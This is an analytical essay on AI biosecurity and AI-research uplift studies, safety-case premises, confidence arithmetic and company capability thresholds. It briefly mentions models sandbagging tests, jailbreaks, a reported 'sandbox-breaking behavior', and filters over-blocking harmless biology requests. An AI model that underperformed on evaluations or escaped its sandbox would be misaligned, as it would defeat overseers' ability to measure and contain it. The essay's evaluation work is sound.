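A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and to whom or what. It can't include routes to harm that nobody has thought of, and a developer's threat model may also miss existing methods that governments keep secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national authorities and testing at least the easiest routes, since an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. For new kinds of attack, they suggest monitoring the model after release and taking it offline if necessary. Barnett and Thiergart add that for misuse, evaluators only need to find the routes that attackers could find, though a government could still find many.

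Testing only the easiest routes gives limited reassurance, because the tasks people find easiest aren't always the ones AI helps with most. In the trial of written and computer-based biology, AI helped a great deal with one coding task and not at all with another. A model could therefore be useless for the route novices would find easiest and very useful for a harder one. A developer has to test several routes to find out which are easiest with its model. A developer also can't take a model offline once it has published the weights and people have copied them.

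Even if the list of routes is complete, the tested tasks may not be steps that an attacker has to take. Barnett and Thiergart say that success at the test task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. Suppose the tax office finds that most people can't calculate depreciation, even with a chatbot. The office can't conclude that these people will file incorrect returns, because some of them will pay an accountant. Similarly, an attacker might not need to do a task that participants fail in a trial.

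The best reply is to test steps that every known route shares, and to have experts look for other routes. Outside experts are useful because, as Goemans and colleagues note, commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on.

It also helps if the test is easier than the real step. If people with AI fail the easier test, they would probably fail the real step too. But if the test is so easy that everyone passes without AI, it will show no uplift however good the model is. The laboratory trial was easier than real life in that it supplied equipment, but harder in that participants had nobody to ask, so a developer couldn't claim that its tasks were easier overall.

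### Participants and elicitation

The premise about participants concerns their success rate with AI, not their uplift. Volunteers' uplift can be larger or smaller than an attacker's, but nobody's uplift in percentage points can exceed their success rate with AI. In the laboratory trial, the 95% range for the AI group's completion rate reached 12.6%. If attackers with AI would do no better than those participants, AI can add at most about 12.6 percentage points to their chance of completing the same tasks. This limit is loose, but it holds regardless of how well the attackers would do without AI.

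Attackers may well do better than the participants, because they care more about the result and can work for longer than eight weeks. A developer can compensate by recruiting people more skilled than the attackers it is worried about, paying them for success and giving them plenty of time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for the people who test a model's safeguards. Its hypothetical developer hires skilled contractors, pays them large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. An uplift study could do the same, although no payment will reproduce every motive an attacker might have.

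The elicitation premise is harder to defend because it covers everything users will learn after release. Novices in the trial of written biology scored about half as much on one test as the best model did alone, so they still had plenty to learn. Goemans and colleagues recommend improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until more work brings little gain, and testing the model as an agent, because someone with technical skill could build an agent that achieves more than a person typing into a chat window.

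These tests can show what a skilled user might get from the model, and the developer can treat that as an upper limit on what novices will learn to do. Even that limit may be too low, because some attackers have data that evaluators don't. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest a safety margin, so that a model counts as too capable somewhat before it reaches a dangerous level.

A model might also deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024. Like any other result, that judgement may not hold for newer models, so their developers would need new evidence.

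### Detection and duration

Most uplift studies are too small to rule out effects that would matter. In a study of typical size, with 55 people in each group and a success rate of about 10% in both, the 95% interval for the difference between groups is roughly ±11 percentage points. A developer could report no significant uplift from such a study even if AI had doubled the true success rate.

A safety case should require the whole interval around the uplift estimate to lie below a limit that the developer sets beforehand. This requirement also gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger study, because a small one will usually fail it.

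The premise about duration can fail even if the study was perfect. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications run on another company's model, which that company may change without telling the application's owner. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a harder case, in which a model keeps learning from its users. Testers would have examined an earlier state of the model, and there might never be a fixed version for them to return to.

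A developer can limit the safety case for an ordinary model to a named version, tools and access conditions, and give the case an end date. The developer can't control what users learn or what other companies release, so it also has to watch for changes that would break one of the other premises. Naming a version doesn't help much if the model keeps learning, so the developer would have to limit what the model can learn or keep testing it.

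### What developers have published

Most public safety cases for advanced AI are templates or invented examples. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it would sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed. Companies usually publish test results and a conclusion about real models, and readers have to work out the argument connecting them.

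Reflection's report on Beam contains something close to an inability argument, and the human evidence for it is a comparison of novices using Beam and Kimi K3. Detection is the weakest premise because the sample was so small. The argument also depends on experts' judgement of the participants' plans.

Anthropic used its 2025 uplift result in a different kind of argument, one about safeguards. Its trial with Claude Opus 4 scored people's written protocols, and the company activated stronger safeguards for that model. Clymer and colleagues quote Anthropic's earlier warning that its next model might require stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's statement that some evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold. A developer needs an argument about safeguards once it can't rule out meaningful uplift. Uplift evidence still helps to show how much the safeguards have to prevent.

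Outsiders often can't check any of this. Paskov and colleagues write that published uplift studies frequently leave out key methods for safety reasons, citing an Anthropic report as an example. Of the 16 studies they discussed with interviewees, three were never expected to be published because of security or commercial concerns. If studies that find high uplift are more likely to stay secret, the public record will understate how much AI helps attackers.

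### How doubt adds up

Suppose experts are 95% confident in each of the six premises, which would be generous for any trial so far. If the premises are independent, the probability that all six are true is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

The experts should therefore be only about 74% confident in the argument as a whole. To reach 95% overall, they would need about 99.1% confidence in each premise.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation for a small part of the template by Goemans and colleagues. That part supports the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Each of its seven components would need about 99.3% confidence for the claim to reach 95%. With illustrative confidences between 60% and 90% for the components, confidence in the claim was 17%.

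Independence is a doubtful assumption, because one mistake can make several premises false. If a developer is wrong about who its attackers are, it may choose the wrong routes, tasks and participants. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about monitoring a model and taking it offline, which may rely on the same budget, team and research. If three of the six premises were always true or false together, they would count as one, and overall confidence would rise from 74% to 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

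Strengthening one premise can also weaken another. With a fixed budget, a developer that makes its tasks longer and more realistic can afford fewer participants, so it strengthens the premise about tasks but weakens the one about detection. Overall confidence is lowest if no two premises fail together, because the doubts then add up. Barrett and colleagues say that this sum is exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only when they are mutually exclusive. The table gives the full range for six premises.

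| Confidence in each premise | Lowest possible overall | If independent | Highest possible overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| 95% | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 80% | 0% | 26% | 80% |

When experts are 80% confident in each premise, which is closer to what a real trial could support than near certainty, how the premises are related affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. It has little effect when experts are nearly certain of every premise.

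If one team supplies all six estimates, a shared blind spot could make every 95% figure too high. No formula for combining the figures would correct that error. This is a good reason to have different people judge different premises.

The 74% is the probability that this argument for the model's safety works, not the probability that the model is safe. The model may be harmless even if a premise is false. For example, a study may have been too small to detect uplift, but the model may give none anyway. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the model is harmless if at least one premise is false. The overall probability that it's harmless would then be 0.74 + (0.26 × 0.6), or about 90%. About 16 of those percentage points would depend on the reasons for the 60% estimate, so the safety case should state those reasons too.

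Multiplying confidences also has the odd effect of giving a more thorough case a lower score. A developer that splits a premise into three and admits some doubt about each will look worse than one that never mentions those doubts. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend that their earlier methods of multiplying confidences or adding doubts be used generally. They now choose the calculation according to how the claims support the conclusion.

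If two kinds of evidence address the same concern in different ways, assessors can multiply their doubts about each to get the combined doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program tested by two methods, with 5% doubt about one and 10% about the other. If the methods fail independently, the combined doubt is only 0.5%. But if assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are different enough, overall confidence drops from 99.5% to about 89.5%.

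The inability argument needs all six premises, so multiplying their confidences is reasonable if they are roughly independent. But a developer could add a separate argument that its safeguards would prevent the harm. If people are 74% confident in the inability argument and 80% confident in the safeguards argument, and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.26 × 0.2, or about 5%. In practice, both arguments may rely on the same list of routes, and a missing route would weaken both.

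Some engineers count doubts instead of estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports how many of the recorded doubts have been resolved, such as nine out of twelve. This rewards a team for writing its doubts down, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. A safety case with nine of twelve doubts resolved could still be weak if one of the remaining three is that the study was too small to detect a doubling.

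### Uplift as a number in a risk model

An inability argument needs uplift to be small. A risk model can accept a large uplift if attacks are rare, rarely succeed or do little damage. In its simplest form, it multiplies three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Clymer and colleagues use a fuller version for a model with safeguards. They write the risk as

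R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across people who give up early and people who keep going. Clymer and colleagues calculate this risk with the protected model available and again with no model, and call the difference uplift. (Their printed formula for the risk with no model uses the success curve for the unprotected model. This must be a slip, because safeguards would then make every model appear to reduce risk.)

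In this analysis, safeguards work by making an attempt take longer. Suppose an attempt takes 40 days with an AI model that has no safeguards, and safeguards add another 50. If 30% of the people who try would spend 40 days but only 10% would spend 90, the safeguards reduce the number who persist long enough to finish by two thirds.

An uplift study can help estimate p(t), but most studies report success at only one point in time. The laboratory trial's main result gives one value for people with AI and one for people without it, both at eight weeks. The rest of the curve has to come from experts' judgement or from records of when participants finished each task.

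### A worked calculation

Suppose people attempt a type of cyberattack 50 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed without AI, and each success does $200 million of damage. The expected harm without AI is 50 × 0.01 × $200 million, or $100 million a year. In a trial, AI multiplies the success rate by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. This estimate is about as uncertain as the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial.

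| Uplift ratio | Expected harm per year | Change due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (lower limit) | $70 million | −$30 million |
| 1.4 (estimate) | $140 million | +$40 million |
| 2.6 (upper limit) | $260 million | +$160 million |

If the developer will accept up to $100 million of added harm, the model passes on the central estimate and fails on the upper limit, so the developer has to decide beforehand which figure to use. The central estimate is a little below the average added harm, because the interval stretches further up than down. If the ratio follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for ratios, the average is about $48 million.

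The other inputs are usually much less certain than the uplift. Suppose the number of attempts and the chance of success without AI could each be five times too high or too low, and the damage three times. If all the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

√((ln 5)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.93)²) ≈ 2.61, and e^2.61 ≈ 13.6

The last term is the uplift ratio, whose interval covers a factor of about 1.93 either way. Expected harm with AI could therefore range from about $10 million to $1.9 billion, a factor of 13.6 either side of $140 million. If a perfect trial removed all uncertainty about uplift, that factor would only fall to 12.5. A better trial would help show whether AI adds to the risk, but would barely narrow the estimate of how large the risk is.

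The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. Goemans and colleagues point out that AI might enable larger or more frequent attacks as well as more skilful ones. If attempts rose from 50 to 75 a year, the expected harm at a ratio of 1.4 would be $210 million, and the added harm would rise from $40 million to $110 million. An uplift study can't measure this change because the researchers decide how many people attempt the task.

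The ratio might not apply to the whole attack, either. If the trial tested one step and an attack needs five independent steps of that kind, the overall ratio could be 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. The added harm would then be about $440 million.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" and say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. Goemans and colleagues instead use a qualitative limit for overall risk, because they think a numerical one would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve. A model like Clymer and colleagues' seems most useful for showing which inputs matter. In the example, the developer would learn more about the size of the risk from better evidence on attempts than from a second trial.

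### Cases that change with the evidence

A safety case that nobody revises will eventually describe an old model. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a team responding to a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) posted on social media. The team can look up what the original case assumed and decide whether the existing safeguards are still enough.

Goemans and colleagues' template requires a monitoring system, a written procedure for revising the case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. In the part that Barrett and colleagues studied, the developer has one day to detect a new kind of attack, five to revise the case and one to withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues warn that such plans could fail because the harm might happen before the developer can respond, and because companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product that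 earns money.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, a developer keeps testing its safeguards after release and promises to correct any problem within a month. They simulated the safeguards suddenly failing and found that a month was quick enough. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because attempts to cause harm take a long time. They chose the month arbitrarily, and they leave open what to do about harms that need only a few days.

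Uplift in speed can matter even if it doesn't change how many people eventually succeed. In the laboratory trial, people with AI grew cells about six days sooner on average. If a later model cut months from a whole project, a developer that relied on responding within a month could run out of time. A trial that counted only how many people finished might still show no uplift.

Lee and colleagues want to automate some of the updating. They build on proposals for "dynamic" safety cases, in which software links each claim to live measurements and, when a result gets worse, flags the claims that depend on it. They also propose a tool for writing safety cases, another that regulators or auditors could use to check them, and a shared registry of approved versions.

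A developer can automatically rerun a benchmark overnight and test its safeguards every day, but it can't recruit 150 novices whenever the model changes. The software could therefore show dozens of recent test results alongside a two-year-old human trial. To avoid relying on an outdated trial, the developer could attach conditions to it when first adding it to the case, such as a benchmark score above which the trial no longer counts as evidence of low uplift. If a new model scored above that threshold, the software would mark the claim as unsupported until someone ran another trial or found a different argument.

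## Capability thresholds in company frameworks

The finance ministry accepts the tax office's case for closing its helpline, provided the office staffs the phones again if the closure raises the share of incorrect returns by more than one percentage point. The office closes the line in some towns first, compares them with the rest, and estimates a rise of 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to +2. The office correctly says this doesn't show a rise of more than one point, and the ministry correctly replies that it doesn't rule one out either. Their agreement set a limit but didn't specify whether the office had to prove the rise was within it or the ministry had to prove the rise was above it.

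AI companies face the same problem with their frameworks. Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. But the evidence can leave it unclear whether a model exceeds that level, and the company needs a rule for that case too.

| 95% interval for the rise | Finding | If the ministry must prove harm | If the office must prove safety |
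|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 4 points | Limit crossed | Phones reopen | Phones reopen |
| −1 to 2 points | Crossing can't be ruled out | Phones stay closed | Phones reopen |
| 0.2 to 0.8 points | Limit not crossed | Phones stay closed | Phones stay closed |

The rise in the bottom row is statistically significant, because the interval excludes zero, but too small to matter. In the middle row, the office can keep the phones closed under one burden of proof but must reopen them under the other, even though the data are the same. Small uplift studies will usually fall in the middle row.

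A finding that a model may have crossed the limit depends on the study as much as on the model. A study with more towns might have produced an interval narrow enough to lie entirely on one side of the limit. A company that has run no study can't rule out crossing either.

### Who gets help, compared with what, and how much

An uplift threshold must specify a group of people, a baseline and an amount. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, quotes the biology wording for High. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 has a comparable level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

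| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with what | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | The model can "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | The model replaces a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat |
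| Google DeepMind, first level | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

The participants in the eight-week laboratory trial fairly closely matched the people described in the first and third rows. Most of those who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues had less background than the people either company has in mind. Google DeepMind's wording refers to resources rather than knowledge, and a trial that gives every participant a laboratory can't provide much evidence about people who don't have one.

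OpenAI's 2021 baseline is hard to reproduce. Suppose 10% of novices would have succeeded with the tools of 2021, 15% succeed with today's web when researchers block AI, and 30% succeed with a new model. A trial would find an uplift of 15 points, but the uplift over the 2021 baseline would be 20. Researchers would have to estimate the other five points because they can't test today's participants under 2021 conditions.

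Still, a fixed baseline year stops a company from keeping its measured uplift small by comparing each model with the last one. But a model can then count as High even if people could get the same help from a competitor's free model. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what other companies' models already do. If a comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report behind the decision. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 would be an argument of this type.

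None of the four thresholds includes a number for how much help is too much. According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, the framework doesn't make clear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to meet the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. That leaves the company free to decide, after seeing the result, how much help is too much.

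### OpenAI's 2024 study

By January 2024, when OpenAI published a trial with GPT-4, people were already arguing about how large an effect must be to count. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned them to work on written tasks about biological threats with either the internet alone or both the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

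The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the results were more worrying than that. Among other things, he objected to the correction OpenAI made for testing many outcomes. Researchers make such corrections because a study that tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests each P value has to be below 0.005 to count as significant.

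The correction also makes real effects easier to miss. Suppose there were 25 experts in each group and their scores had a standard deviation of two points, which is a guess. The standard error of the difference would be

SE = 2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57

If GPT-4 truly raised experts' scores by 0.88, the study would have had about a 34% chance of detecting the effect without a correction, and about a 10% chance with a correction for ten outcomes. The correction guards against false alarms, which makes sense when a company wants to announce a benefit, but it is a poor choice when a company wants to show its model is safe, because missing a real effect is then the more serious mistake.

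If the same guess is right, the 95% interval for the experts' gain would be about −0.2 to +2.0 points, so Marcus was right that the study didn't show safety. It also couldn't show danger, because nobody knew whether even a two-point rise in the accuracy of written answers would make an attack more likely to succeed.

### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had a larger effect to explain. In one of its trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model. Anthropic reported average scores of about 63% with Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5, from groups of eight to ten people. (The ratio of 1.82 in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is for written laboratory protocols.)

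The ratio is less precise than it looks. If each group had nine people and a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.7 to 3.6. A company that regarded a tripled score as dangerous could not show from this result whether Opus 4 had reached that point.

The trial also measured only plans, while the threshold covered helping people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. To claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to show that better plans lead to more weapons, which no trial could have shown.

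Anthropic therefore said only that it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It activated its third AI Safety Level, or ASL-3, which added filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. It called the step precautionary and provisional. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, did not get the stricter safeguards.

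This rule takes the ministry's side of the argument, because the developer has to show that its model is safe. The data on Opus 4 would not have triggered anything under a rule that required proof of danger. Anthropic could follow the stricter rule partly because it had the safeguards ready. It had also made the security standard slightly easier to meet eight days before the release, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the revision minor, but readers need to know what "ASL-3" covered on that date to understand what the decision to apply those safeguards meant.

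### OpenAI's "High" models

OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology. It said it was being cautious and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June it had told reporters that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High. Fortune (2025) described the worry as "novice uplift", meaning that people with limited scientific knowledge could create dangerous weapons.

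The two companies' findings were nearly the same, but OpenAI's label is easier to misread than Anthropic's wording, which showed the uncertainty. Someone who reads that a model "is High" will reasonably think OpenAI has shown that the model can help novices make weapons. Anyone who uses a High classification as evidence of uplift should first check whether OpenAI measured uplift or only failed to rule it out.

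A model's label determines which safeguards OpenAI requires. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI had rated earlier models High for cyber capabilities, but in August 2026 it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in its next model. That finding was as uncertain as the one for ChatGPT agent, but it affected work inside the company as well as a product launch.

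Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an alert level below the capability threshold. This gives the company time to respond, although it has to guess how far below the threshold to set the alert level.

### Known and novel weapons in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that its best model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a level of capability it calls CB-1. It had previously said only that it couldn't rule out such help. The new judgment appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The laboratory trial doesn't contradict the judgment, because its participants used models from a year earlier. But no published laboratory trial supports it for this model either, so Anthropic is relying on weaker evidence than a trial would give.

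The disputed threshold is now CB-2, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic finds, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed it, and the company kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

Anthropic has changed what CB-2 means. A threshold it added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a later wording referred to assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and in May 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a requirement that the model functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. The company calls this a clarification, but replacing a specialist sounds harder than assisting a team, so a model found to be below CB-2 under the new wording may provide more uplift than the old wording would have allowed.

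The new wording makes the counterfactual more explicit. Anthropic asks what a team could do with the model that, in a world with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The team must be able to manage the whole project, from design to use, and the weapon must be capable of harm at least on the scale of COVID-19. An evaluator can't test any of that directly, so Anthropic has expert teams work on safer problems.

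*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results for the November model. Teams had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

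If the teams used all 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimates imply a speed-up of about 7.5 times with Mythos 5.2 and 4.2 times with Opus 5.5. There was no control group, so these estimates, including the 15 days for Mythos 5.2, are judgements about how long the work would have taken without the models. METR's first developer trial showed that people can be very wrong about the time AI saves them. The low feasibility scores are better evidence about the threshold, because a team that quickly produces impractical designs hasn't replaced a leading specialist. But the scores don't show whether the designs were poor because of the model or because 16 hours is very little time.

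thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what higher number would have put it above. The complaint is fair, because a feasibility score of 3 is reassuring only if someone decided beforehand that, say, 6 would be alarming.

### A threshold with a number

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons likely related to automation. A doubling means as much progress in one year as the company would expect in two years at the baseline rate. If normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

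This is different from doubling what researchers get done. Twice as much research effort may produce much less than twice the progress if, for example, everyone is waiting for the same computers. That is how Anthropic's staff could rate themselves about 12 times as productive without anyone finding that progress was 12 times as fast.

The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without them. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

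Nobody can randomly assign half of Anthropic's staff to work without AI for a year, so the evidence comes from comparing the company with its own past. METR's developer trials are randomized, but they measure how long a task takes, which is only indirectly related to the pace of AI progress. For its review of Anthropic, METR used the growth of the company's benchmark scores. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

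That interval contains 2, so Anthropic can't use it to show whether progress has doubled. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. But its baseline was the period before October 2025, when AI was already helping researchers somewhat. If that help had made progress 10% faster, the estimate compared with no AI at all would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1. However, if the fastest period without AI was quicker than the average rate METR used, the right figure would be lower than 1.9.

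People drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with a bot, follows the company's statements:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 5 November | METR | Plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, but that is uncertain |
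| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | Threshold met, based on what it expects from future models |

METR calculated that the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97. That is just below the threshold of 2, but with so much uncertainty the difference has no practical meaning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models hadn't crossed the threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Crossing a threshold is a reason for stronger safeguards, but doesn't by itself mean that disaster is likely.

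Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and read the public version of the review as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the review. thezvi also objected to the finding for Mythos 5.2, though he noted that METR's estimate was for a newer internal model. The November card and filing can both be right, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's overall rate of progress.

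The filing could give a firmer answer than the measurements alone allowed because the policy covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Including expected doublings makes sense because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have built the better models, so a company that waited for proof would act late. Anthropic had already written in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked.

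Outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a trend. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration they should bring, or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. This matters less when the company declares a threshold met, since it has little to gain by exaggerating its own obligations, although a company selling shares might like investors to think its research is accelerating. A forecast that a threshold would not be met would deserve much more suspicion.

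### When caution is worth the cost

The case for acting on a mere possibility depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C their cost. Safeguards are worth having if

p × L > C

Suppose filters on a model would cost $100 million a year, including the value of the useful work they block, and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm a year if the model were dangerous. The filters are worth it once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. A company that waited until it was 95% sure would leave a probably dangerous model unprotected to save $100 million a year.

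The same reasoning suggests that the burden of proof should vary with the response. Halting development at a cost of $1 billion would be justified only if p exceeded 50%. A company that can't rule out a risk therefore has good reason to add a filter, but only a weak reason to stop work for a year unless the possible harm is far larger.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it tuned the filters conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in less than 5% of sessions, which could mean up to 50,000 sessions in a million. If one session in 100,000 came from someone planning an attack, at most ten of those 50,000 would come from attackers.

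The burden falls mostly on biologists. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. Organizations can apply for access to Mythos, which is easier for a large laboratory than for a student working alone. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks added no safety. They occurred because the company acted before it had better filters, and someone who thinks the risk was real can still regard that decision as reasonable.

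Caution can also reduce what people learn about uplift. Once a company has decided to keep its safeguards on every new model, it has little reason to run an expensive trial with 300 novices, because the result won't change what it does next. But the company still needs to know whether it could relax those safeguards for biologists, and it can't determine that just from being unable to rule out that a model has crossed the capability threshold.

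## How long a result may be relied on

The last participants in the eight-week laboratory trial finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. If a company relies on the result for six months from publication, it will stop in August 2026, when the data are a year old. Counting from the participants' last day instead would end the six months in February 2026, at about the time the paper came out.

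The period of reliance is how long a decision continues to rely on a result. It makes more sense to count from the participants' last day than from publication, because the result describes what people could do then. The delay before publication therefore adds to the result's age. If researchers finish a trial every T months and take L months to publish, the newest published result is always between L and L + T months old. With a trial every six months and a six-month delay, that is six to twelve months.

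The end of the period is a deadline for someone to review the result, because evidence rarely becomes worthless on a particular day. The reviewer may run a new trial or find good reasons why the old result still holds.

### What can end the period

Developers and lawmakers use four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six months have passed | Slow changes that nobody noticed, whatever their cause | Anything that happens before the date |
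| Added training or compute | The developer has used four times as much computing power | Large changes to the developer's own model | Better outside tools, more practised users, other companies' models |
| A change in capability or use | A benchmark score passes a set level, or the model gains a web browser | Changes that someone is tracking | Changes that nobody is tracking |
| An incident or new finding | Someone gets round the safeguards, or a new trial finds high uplift | Problems that nobody predicted | Dangers that haven't yet caused visible trouble |

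Suppose a developer doesn't change its model for a year. Meanwhile, an outside programmer releases a free agent that works with the model, and users get a year's practice. Uplift could double without setting off any trigger based on training. An incident might reveal the increase, but an attack can take a year to prepare, so six months without one is weak evidence that uplift hasn't changed.

A fixed date prompts a check even if nobody suspects that the result is out of date, but the check may come some time after a change. If a change is equally likely at any time, the average wait for the next check is half the interval, which is three months for six-monthly checks and six months for yearly ones. It therefore makes sense to combine the triggers and act on whichever comes first. A trigger that takes little effort to monitor can prompt a quick check, and a trial is needed only if that check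 raises concerns.

### The European code

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and listing the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would fail. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the explanation "has been materially undermined". Such grounds include one of the listed conditions occurring, further training, new tools, and a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one.

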